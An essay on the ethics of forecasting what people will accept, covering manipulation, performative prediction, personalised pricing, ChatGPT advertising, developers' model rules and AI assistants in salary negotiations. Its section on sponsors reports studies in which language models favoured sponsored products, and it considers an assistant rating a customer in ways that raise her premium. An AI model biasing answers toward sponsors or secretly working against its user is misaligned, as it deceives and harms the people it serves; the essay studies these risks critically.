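Prediction alone doesn't reduce a person's autonomy; any loss depends on what the counterparty does with the forecast. In her TED talk *Beware the Power of Prediction*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that efforts to predict the future "go hand in hand with efforts to control it". That is a fair description of the trade in forecasts, since counterparties buy them to act on them, but it doesn't show that an unused forecast does any harm.

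### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. A persuader openly gives reasons, and someone who coerces openly removes the acceptable alternatives. A manipulator affects the decision without the other person noticing. Manipulators typically also exploit weaknesses in how people decide and target particular individuals, but influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation. Targeting makes manipulation worse because people find it harder to resist influence fitted to their own weaknesses.

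Only some of Uber's methods for keeping drivers on the road meet this definition. Susser and colleagues judge that maps mixing current demand with predicted demand were manipulative because they misled drivers. Lining up the next trip before the current one ended was not obviously manipulative, since drivers could see what the app was doing. Messages telling a driver that she was $10 short of a round figure were not obviously manipulative either, because they were neither hidden nor closely targeted. Manipulation would be a concern if Uber secretly matched those earnings goals to a driver's bills as they fell due. That would resemble the alleged but unproven practice of staffing apps offering less to nurses in debt.

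Bea's offer is targeted and the forecast behind it is hidden, but it is less clear that the employer has exploited a weakness in how she decides. If $51,000 beats her present salary and she has no other offer, she reasons well when she accepts. The employer has learned about her alternatives but has not interfered with her reasoning. By contrast, an employer whose model forecasts that she decides badly when tired and rushed might send the offer at 11 p.m. with a midnight deadline, to get a decision she might not endorse in the morning.

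Concealment may still affect Bea. If she assumes that $51,000 is the standard rate, she has no reason to ask for more. Susser and colleagues' definition covers influences that go unnoticed because they undermine assumptions people can usually rely on, and the FTC's theory about listed prices is similar. But Ana makes the same mistake about an offer nobody tailored to her. If the employer meant to mislead both women, it has wronged both, and the forecast only makes the wrong to Bea worse.

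*Is it getting too personal?* (Holmen, 2023) rejects the main reasons for thinking that personalised advertisements are worse for autonomy than generic ones, and concludes that the two are morally equivalent. A generic advertisement that plays on everybody's fear of ageing also exploits a weakness. Holmen may be right that both do the same kind of wrong, but a seller who can find each person's weakness will probably succeed more often.

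The manipulation argument also faces a more practical difficulty, because the employer could tell Bea about the forecast. If the offer letter said "our model estimates that you will accept this", nothing would be hidden and the salary would still be $51,000. The argument is therefore a good reason to require disclosure and to forbid offers timed for moments of weakness, but not to ban forecasts of what people will accept after thinking it over.

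### Forecasts that come true because someone acted on them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change what they predict in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. Their opening example is a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks she is likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely.

They work through the mathematics with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic can describe job offers. Suppose that 70% of workers with a certain kind of employment history accept low offers. Once employers use a model, workers whom it expects to accept see fewer good offers, so more of them settle for a low one:

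share who accept = 70 + 0.25 × (forecast − 50)

The first model, trained on old data, forecasts 70% acceptance. Employers act on the forecast, and 75% accept. A model retrained on the new data forecasts 75%, and acceptance rises to 76.25%. With further retraining, the forecast and the outcome converge at about 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable. It looks perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts raised the acceptance rate by about 6.7 points.

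Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data an employer collects there never give it a reason to change the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the truth. A model's accuracy therefore does not prove that it has not influenced people's choices.

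A predictor can even improve its score by exaggerating. If the model in the example forecasts 90%, acceptance rises to 80%. The forecast is now 10 points too high, but its average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170 because the workers' choices have become more alike. This calculation assumes a second group of equal size that mirrors the first and starts with a 30% acceptance rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning.

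Bea cannot know what the employer would have offered without the forecast. Her acceptance and Ana's both enter their pay records, which the next employer may buy, so even a low offer that Ana got by chance can become the basis of a later forecast. But if half of all random offers are low, Ana has about a 3% chance of getting five low ones in a row, whereas Bea will get five if five employers in succession act on the same forecast. Cen and Raghavan (2022) raise this worry about hiring in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. Human employers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them underrates may appeal to another, but a popular algorithm can underrate the same person every time.

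But some forecasts give people more choices. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. If an insurer predicts that a driver will leave and keeps her by offering a discount, it has made its forecast false and given her an option she didn't have before. Every seller also has to decide what to offer, and nobody has a right to see every offer a seller might have made. The loss of autonomy is slight when a person misses a coupon, but serious when forecasts repeatedly keep her from something important, such as a promotion.

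Competition matters too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its predictions its "performative power". In the simple model they describe, a monopolist has the most performative power, the ability to personalise increases it, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none. Likewise, knowing that Bea would accept $51,000 would be worth little to employers competing to hire her.

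### Relying on a counterparty's goodwill

Suppose the employer learns that Bea would accept $51,000 and kindly offers her $60,000 anyway. Pettit's account implies that she may still have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes his definition that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard example is a slave whose master leaves him alone. He is better off than the slave of a cruel master, but he isn't free, because the master can change his mind. The eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley thought the American colonists weren't free either, even though they were lightly taxed, because a parliament that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

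Bea's salary depends on her employer's goodwill in a similar way. Next year the employer could freeze her pay, knowing that she would stay.

The obvious answer is that Bea, unlike a slave, can leave. Her employer's power comes from her lack of other offers, which the forecast only reveals. In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, the political theorist Robert Taylor argues that competition restrains market power, and in the limit eliminates it, and so protects freedom in Pettit's sense. If Ana has no other offers either, her employer has the same power over her but doesn't know it.

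The employer's ignorance may get Ana a better offer, but it isn't the sort of protection Pettit's followers have in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one school holds that power stops being arbitrary when commonly known rules control it reliably, even if circumstances change. An employer's ignorance lasts only until somebody sells the employer a forecast. The forecast removes one of the few things that limited how much Bea's dependence harmed her, though it doesn't create that dependence.

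*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* takes up the philosopher Gerald Gaus's objection that this view of freedom leads to absurd conclusions because it counts barely felt constraints as unfreedom. A supermarket that knows a shopper would pay 20 cents more for eggs has little control over her life. Defenders of Pettit's view can reply that domination comes in degrees. If so, the argument is strong when a person has a lot at stake and can't easily go elsewhere, as with a job or compulsory car insurance, and very weak for eggs.

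It also affects which remedies count, because the aim is to make the master "less of a master", as the encyclopedia puts it, rather than a nicer one. ZipRecruiter's managers refused to charge any customer more than $499, but they could have changed their minds. Britain's rule on renewal prices serves the aim better because insurers can't lawfully drop it, however well they forecast who will stay.

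### Being treated as an individual

The model predicts Bea's choices using data about other people, so she might object that the employer has treated her as a typical member of a group and not as an individual.

An employer can't avoid generalising. Liu and Liang (2020) point out that evidence that seems to be about one person often relies on generalisations about others. Hearing someone call another person "sweetie" suggests that they are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are. An interviewer who thinks Bea looks eager is also relying on how other people behave. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that the duty to treat people as individuals isn't a duty to avoid generalisations. He bases it on respect for people as individuals, and draws his sense of "individuals" from philosophical work on autonomy.

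Cen and Raghavan offer a more practical standard. A decision-maker should not presume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person, and should take more care to rule out an exception as the possible harm grows. They ask how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. More data can't remove all the uncertainty, because some of what will affect the person hasn't happened yet. Extra detail can even increase the uncertainty, since fewer past cases closely resemble the person. In their extreme example, no forecast made at birth could justify locking up a newborn as a future murderer.

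A decision can fail this standard even if no one can prove it was mistaken. A defendant who is denied bail can't show that she would have turned up for her trial, but she can argue that the evidence was too weak to justify holding her.

Cen and Raghavan focus mainly on decisions such as bail and loans, where the person can't overrule the result. Bea can prove the model wrong by refusing $51,000, though she may lose the job. If software ranks an applicant near the bottom because she seems unlikely to join, she gets no chance to prove it wrong. The right to be an exception therefore matters more when a forecast shuts someone out than when it sets the terms of an offer.

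It also does little to help Bea if the forecast was right, because then she wasn't an exception. More information about her would make the forecast more individual, but it would also help the employer find the lowest salary she would take. The usual $60,000 doesn't depend on any difference between Bea and Ana, and both would have preferred it.

Véliz says in her talk that someone refused a loan for failing a stated requirement can check whether she met it, but if the refusal rests on a prediction, "there's no way you can contest that". This is too strong. The Austrian phone customer CK won a right to an explanation of her credit assessment, and anyone can dispute a wrong entry in her file or argue, as Cen and Raghavan suggest, that the evidence didn't justify the harm. But Véliz's point applies to Bea, who can hardly dispute a forecast that she would accept $51,000 once she has accepted it.

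In her 2026 book *Prophecy*, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, Véliz says surveillance and prediction are designed "to misappropriate our autonomy". That description fits some forecasts, such as one that identifies the hour when a person makes their worst decisions. It doesn't seem to fit a forecast that gets a driver a discount.

### When the predicted person comes out ahead

Suppose instead that the model correctly forecasts that Bea will refuse anything below $63,000. The employer offers her $63,000, while Ana gets the usual $60,000. The forecast has made Bea $3,000 better off, so any remaining complaint must be about autonomy.

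A person who gets a good price can still object to being manipulated. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) accept that manipulation can cost people money but think the deeper harm is to their autonomy. In a longer article, they add that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, even if she would have made the same choice without it. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. A customer whom a seller secretly steers into a bargain has this kind of complaint, but Bea doesn't if the employer only made her a plain offer of $63,000.

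Bea also remains dependent on the employer's goodwill, and Pettit's account is designed to cover dependence on even a kind master. Selling her forecast for a single payment of $1,000 would make her richer but no less dependent. Control over the forecast would help more. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob's power over her isn't arbitrary, because he uses it on her instructions. If Bea could decide who used her forecast and withdraw it when she liked, her position would be closer to Andrea's.

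The argument about narrowed choices holds only in part. Higher pay can make up for an earlier low salary, but not for a career that employers never let Bea try. If the forecast brings her an offer she would otherwise never have had, the argument no longer applies. The complaint about individual treatment is weak too, because by Cen and Raghavan's standard a decision that risks little harm requires little care.

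Coker and Izaret (2020), in *Progressive Pricing*, argue that charging people according to their willingness to pay is more ethical than charging everyone the same. Their argument is about how much each person should pay, so even if it is right, it doesn't address objections to hidden influence or to depending on a seller's restraint. Someone who objects only to high prices has no reason to object when a forecast lowers them.

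### What people think is unfair

Long before companies had software to predict a customer's choices, people disliked the use of such predictions to set a personal price. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported telephone surveys of residents of Toronto and Vancouver. One question described a landlord who learns that his tenant has taken a job near the house, infers that the tenant is unlikely to move, and raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. 91% of respondents called this unfair.

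But 82% also called it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, although every customer would pay the same. The researchers concluded that people feel entitled to their usual terms. People generally accept a price rise that covers a seller's higher costs, but not one that takes advantage of a buyer's greater need.

The wording of a price also affects whether people think it is fair. When a popular car was in short supply, 71% of respondents thought it unfair for a dealer to start charging $200 above the list price, but only 42% objected to a dealer withdrawing a $200 discount. Sellers who raise the list price and personalise the discount may therefore provoke less anger than those who openly add a surcharge.

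Recent polls find similar disapproval of personalised prices, though campaign groups paid for several of them. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026), nearly 80% of US voters said it was unfair for companies to set prices using personal data. Opposition was lower in a Canadian poll of 1,931 people, in which half agreed that algorithmic pricing was unfair and half wanted a ban (Canadian Press, 2026). But the pollster's definition included prices that change with the time of day, so some respondents may have been judging something closer to surge pricing.

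That difference seems to matter to people. In focus groups that the American Economic Liberties Project (2026) held for its campaign, most participants distinguished sharply between prices based on who the buyer is and prices based on market conditions. Many at first confused personalised pricing with inflation, which is a reason to be careful with short poll questions.

Cost is clearly a large part of the worry. In a poll for a food workers' union, 68% of Americans feared that personalised pricing would raise the cost of goods and 5% expected it to lower prices, according to Gizmodo's *Majority of Americans Support Ban on Surveillance Pricing and Electronic Shelf Labels*. A survey by Talker Research comes closer to separating concern about control from concern about money. It found that 48% of Americans would be more likely to use a shop that let them opt out of data-based pricing, even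 if they missed personalised discounts, while 42% said the choice would make no difference. People may be less willing to give up a discount when shopping than they say they are in a survey.

None of these polls compares someone in Ana's position with someone in Bea's. But the outcry over Instacart's price tests, which the company said were random, suggests that many people would object to both offers.

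## What an AI assistant owes the person being predicted

An AI assistant's duties to the person being predicted depend on its role. It may be talking to that person, and its maker could sell forecasts of her choices. It may be working for an employer or insurer that wants to predict what she will do. Or it may be bargaining for her while the other side tries to work out what she will accept. The duties differ mainly because a job applicant whom an employer asks about may never have used the assistant or agreed to anything.

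### The intention economy

People often discuss a purchase with a chatbot before any seller knows about it. Someone who asks in March whether her car is worth repairing may not visit a dealer until May. University of Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn warned that companies would trade in such early signs. Their paper, *Beware the Intention Economy*, came out on 30 December 2024, according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025).

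Chaudhary and Penn described a market in which an assistant forecasts what its user will want, influences her while she is still deciding, and sells the forecast in real time to companies that can meet the need. The University of Cambridge summary of their paper gives the example of a chatbot that recalls its user feeling overworked and offers to book a film they had discussed. Networks of bidders would compete, out of the user's sight, to make such offers. Chaudhary and Penn thought political organisations could use the same method.

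Little of this existed when they wrote, and they called it an "aspiration" of the industry. The early signs they cited were mostly remarks and research projects. OpenAI had asked in 2023 for data that expressed human intention, Nvidia's chief executive had talked about using language models to work out what people want, and Meta had released a dataset on intent in 2021. Apple came closer to a product with App Intents, which connects apps to its assistant Siri and lets developers supply predictions of what a person might do next, but its purpose was to suggest actions to the phone's owner. These signs were weak evidence of a plan to sell forecasts, because a company may want software to recognise intentions only to make it follow instructions better.

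### Advertising in ChatGPT

Part of this market existed by late 2026. OpenAI shows ads to people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that it picks them from the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats or memories. A language model interprets what the user intends over several turns of the conversation, and the system auctions the ad space, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. OpenAI reports in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, though that figure is not limited to the plans with ads.

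The news site 404 Media ran ads in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can also target people by uploading their email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to its users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) summarises the test and OpenAI's reply. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users before it can target the list. OpenAI said advertisers cannot see which individuals matched, and that it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours.

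The auction and the software that interprets intent both resemble what Chaudhary and Penn predicted. The main difference is what the buyer receives. Verisk sells an insurer a forecast about a named driver, while OpenAI keeps its forecast and sells the chance to show an ad to someone its software predicts is interested. These reports do not show OpenAI selling an estimate of the most a user would pay.

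An advertiser can still learn something when a user clicks, because it can choose which conversation topics to target. Suppose an airline runs one ad in conversations about holidays and another, with its own link, in conversations about funerals. Someone who arrives through the funeral link probably needs a seat this week and won't compare many fares, so the airline could charge her more, even though OpenAI has told it nothing about her.

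In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. She moves from an assistant that is supposed to serve her to one that a seller pays for, without leaving ChatGPT. If she keeps talking as freely as before, she may reveal what she would pay, much as the shopping agents described earlier revealed what their users would pay.

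### Whether models favour sponsors

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue.

Language models can favour a sponsor's products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues on conflicts of interest in chatbots, using twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, except when the products were harmful. According to the paper, educating users is not a solution in those cases.

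So the bias is easy to remove, but only a user who knows about it will think to ask. She may not notice it from the quality of the answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of personalised advertising in chatbots, telling models to serve ads while they answered lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. A person who sends an agent to shop for her may not see the ads at all. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertising to AI agents through the protocol that connects those agents to outside tools.

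These experiments tested language models, not ChatGPT's advertising system, so they don't show that OpenAI has broken its promise. But the promise covers only ChatGPT's answers, not what OpenAI does with the conversation. ChatGPT could give a user excellent advice about her car while separate software read the same conversation to decide which dealer's ad to show her.

### What the developers' rules allow

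Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the principals of its model, Claude, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude), and the users of those products.

An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default refuse to deceive users in ways that could harm them, to create false urgency or to help with unauthorised data collection. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere.

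Under these rules, a car insurer that uses Claude to talk to customers about renewals can tell it not to discuss competitors' prices, as long as Claude admits to a driver who asks that it can't help with that. The insurer can't have Claude falsely tell a driver that her quote expires at midnight. The rules leave open whether the insurer can have Claude rate, after each conversation, how likely the driver is to leave, and send the rating to the pricing department.

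Askell and colleagues want Claude to give an operator the benefit of the doubt if an instruction makes sense for "a legitimately operating business", and insurers routinely forecast who will renew. If the rating earns the driver a discount, she has little to complain about. If it adds $200 to her premium, Claude has worked against her while appearing to help. Operators may not use Claude against users' "basic interests", but whether a $200 increase does that is a matter of judgment. The driver would probably object if she knew about the rating, which is a good reason for Claude to refuse to rate her unless the insurer tells her about it.

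OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the top level of rules now puts more emphasis on preventing breaches of the law and the exposure of private personal information. Developers and users can't override rules at that level. But the insurer's rating might not break a rule about exposure, because the insurer already has the conversation and the rating only draws a conclusion from it.

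The documents also differ in how they treat people who are not principals. In a negotiation, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests". Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it is interacting with, though it may keep information to itself. OpenAI's value of care includes attention to the circumstances of people the model's work affects, and respect for social and professional norms. That wording more clearly includes people outside the conversation, such as a job applicant a manager asks about. Under Anthropic's rules, an operator can't have Claude cause significant harm to third parties, but a low salary offer may not count as significant harm.

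In a Model Spec passage on prediction, OpenAI writes that its models should consider what a user might choose after more thought and help her think, but must not let a forecast of her choice replace the choice. An assistant that expects its user to accept a premium should therefore still ask her.

Neither document guarantees this behaviour. Anthropic admits that Claude might not always live up to its constitution and that some specialised models don't fully fit the document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Forecasting another person's choices is difficult because it may be lawful, useful and harmful at once.

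### Loyalty as a legal duty

Some legal scholars would make loyalty a duty of the company, so that it wouldn't depend on how well a model follows its rules. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in a 2016 article that some online companies are "information fiduciaries". Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and doctors, have to act in their clients' interests because clients must trust them with matters the clients can't check themselves. Balkin thought people depend similarly on companies that collect their data, so those companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He did not think these duties ruled out earning money from advertising.

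In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed barring a company from processing people's data, or designing its products, in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They wanted developers to minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain and give priority to users' interests.

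Such a duty has the advantage of covering the company's records as well as the assistant's answers. A chatbot's maker would break it by selling an insurer a forecast that a user would renew at a higher price, even if the chatbot had told her nothing false. A clearly labelled ad for a rival insurer probably would not break it, and might save her money. The airline's funeral link falls somewhere between these cases, because the chatbot's maker didn't set the fare but did design a system that lets the airline recognise people in a hurry.

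Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe a duty to shareholders, whose profits may depend on using data in ways that harm users. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. That answers the legal point, but a company that depends on advertising revenue would still have a strong reason to interpret users' interests narrowly.

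A company can also try to limit its duties through its terms of service. Loyal Agent Evals, a project that tests AI agents against legal standards, uses fiduciary duty as its baseline and considers how customers might contract for specific kinds of loyal behaviour. Its April 2026 run included 40 scenarios with a consumer as the client and 7 with a business. The project treats one section of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, as a minimum protection that contracts can't remove. That section lets a person undo certain mistakes she made when dealing with someone else's automated agent, if the agent gave her no chance to correct them. It would not help a user whose own agent revealed her limit.

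### The lowest salary a candidate would take

These ideas mostly protect the assistant's own user, so they are harder to apply when the user is the counterparty. Suppose a manager gives an assistant Dana's job application and asks for the lowest salary she would take. The job is worth $75,000 a year to the company, and Dana has written that she hopes to earn about $60,000.

A single figure would mislead him, because the studies described earlier found that language models predict individuals' choices poorly. An honest assistant would instead give rough probabilities and warn that they are guesses. The middle columns of the table show what it might estimate from the application. The last two show how its estimates might change if the manager bought a data broker's file showing that Dana owes $30,000 on credit cards and has missed two payments. The percentages are invented, and debt may not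 predict anyone's decision this well.

| Offer | Chance she accepts, from application | Company's average gain | Chance she accepts, with debts | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | 40% | $9,200 | 80% | $18,400 |
| $56,000 | 70% | $13,300 | 90% | $17,100 |
| $60,000 | 90% | $13,500 | 97% | $14,550 |

Based only on Dana's application, the company's best offer is the $60,000 she asked for. Offering the lowest salary she might take, which the manager wanted, would probably lose her. When the company also considers her debts, its best offer falls to $52,000, though her work is worth the same. The company gains another $4,900 on average, Dana earns $8,000 less if she accepts, and the chance of a deal drops from 90% to 80%.

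An assistant that is loyal to its user and honest with everyone else can help a recruiter use Dana's job application to predict what pay she will accept. Dana sent the application to the company to get an offer, and recruiters have always made such guesses. The assistant can't falsely tell Dana that $52,000 is the most the company pays for the job, but it doesn't have to mention the company's limit.

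Honesty doesn't stop the manager from using Dana's debts, because the assistant may never speak to her, but the law might. If the file is a consumer report, the company needs Dana's authorisation under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the assistant should ask whether she gave it. But she may have signed a form because the job involves handling money. In that case, she agreed to let the company check whether she could be tempted to steal, and the manager now wants to use the report to judge how badly she needs a salary. Neither loyalty nor honesty rules out that use, so the assistant would have to refuse out of concern for Dana herself.

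A legal duty of loyalty could, oddly, protect the information Dana volunteered better than the information a data broker sold. She trusted the company with her application, so a duty like the one Richards and Hartzog propose might restrict how the company used it. She never trusted the broker with anything, so the broker might owe her no such duty. A duty on her bank not to share information about her debts would be more useful, because it would apply before the manager opened the file.

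A stricter rule would have assistants refuse to estimate the worst deal anyone would accept. It would be easy to state and would protect Dana in both versions of the case. But the manager could get around it by asking how likely she is to accept $52,000, then $56,000, then $60,000. If the assistant refused those questions too, it could not tell him that a low offer would probably fail, and Dana might miss an offer of $60,000. The rule would also stop it from telling Dana the most the company would pay. The rule could protect only individuals, but then the assistant couldn't help a student buying a used car from its owner estimate what the owner might accept.

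A narrower rule would serve Dana better. The assistant could use the market rate, her experience and what she has asked for, but refuse to use evidence of how badly she needs the money. This would rule out her debts whether or not she had signed a form. Some facts would still be hard to handle. Her application may show that she hasn't worked for eight months, which may be relevant to her skills but also suggests that she can't wait long for a better offer. The assistant can say that it ignored the gap, but neither Dana nor the manager can easily check. The rule would therefore work best for data that has to be bought separately, because the assistant can refuse to open the file.

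### When the assistant bargains for her

Dana could use her own assistant to negotiate. It would have to keep her lowest acceptable salary secret, which is difficult for the reasons given in the discussion of shopping agents, and under Anthropic's rules it could not lie about the figure. Human negotiators often have more freedom. The American Bar Association's model rules tolerate a lawyer's bluff about what settlement a client would accept, because negotiators don't ordinarily take such statements as fact. An AI agent has a reason to avoid bluffing, since people may not know which convention it follows.

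An assistant can also reveal Dana's limit by declining to discuss it in some cases but not others. Suppose it tells employers that she won't go below $60,000 whenever that is true, and otherwise declines to discuss her limit. An employer that knows this can infer from a refusal that she would take less. The assistant therefore has to decline every time, including when the truth would help her. It can still ask for $65,000 and explain why her work is worth it.

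The assistant owes Dana more than secrecy. It could estimate what an employer would conclude from her application and use to push her pay down, then warn her about those weaknesses before she applies. Askell and colleagues want Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, and Dana would probably want to know that an eight-month gap makes her look desperate. If she has another offer, the assistant could advise her to mention it.

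She may also want to know who supplies the other side's assistant. The constitution says that Claude may negotiate with another instance of itself acting for a different person. Even if the two instances share no information, the same company may then hold both sides' negotiating limits. An estate agent who acts for both buyer and seller generally needs the informed consent of both. A similar rule would make sense here, along with a ban on using either side's limit to help the other.

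### Whether scruples handicap the user

One objection is that an assistant that refuses to make these forecasts only puts its user at a disadvantage. If Dana's prospective employer can't get an estimate based on her debts, a less careful rival can, and will pay its staff less. In the example, refusing costs the company an average of $4,900 on this one hire. The manager could also switch to another assistant, or read the file himself and guess.

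Some of the supposed disadvantage protects the company. If it does not have Dana's authorisation, an assistant that refuses may save it from a lawsuit. The assistant can also keep the company's limit private without being dishonest, and this gives the manager most of what he would want from a lie.

It is unclear whether lying would gain the manager anything more. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, one seller's agent lost a profitable sale because it lied, but the agents that could consult their users got better deals and also misled the other side more often. Neither result isolates the effect of dishonesty, so the manager can't conclude from them that an honest assistant will cost him money.

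The objection also leaves out the assistant's other users. A widely used assistant may serve the manager today and Dana tomorrow, and a manager becomes an applicant when he changes jobs. When the assistant uses Dana's debts to lower her pay, the manager mostly gains what she loses, and in the example the total shrinks slightly because they fail to agree more often. If the work is worth $75,000 and Dana would take no less than $50,000 without the debts, a deal creates $25,000 in value. Lowering the chance of agreement from 90% to 80% reduces the average value from $22,500 to $20,000, so users as a whole would have no reason to want this service.

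But the employer, rather than users as a whole, chooses which assistant to buy, and the employer keeps the $4,900. If one developer refuses such requests and another accepts them, some employers will switch, and the careful developer will lose business without protecting many applicants. A developer's rules can keep its own assistant from taking part, but only a law that forbids employers to set pay from such data would also bind a manager who switched to another assistant or did the calculation himself.
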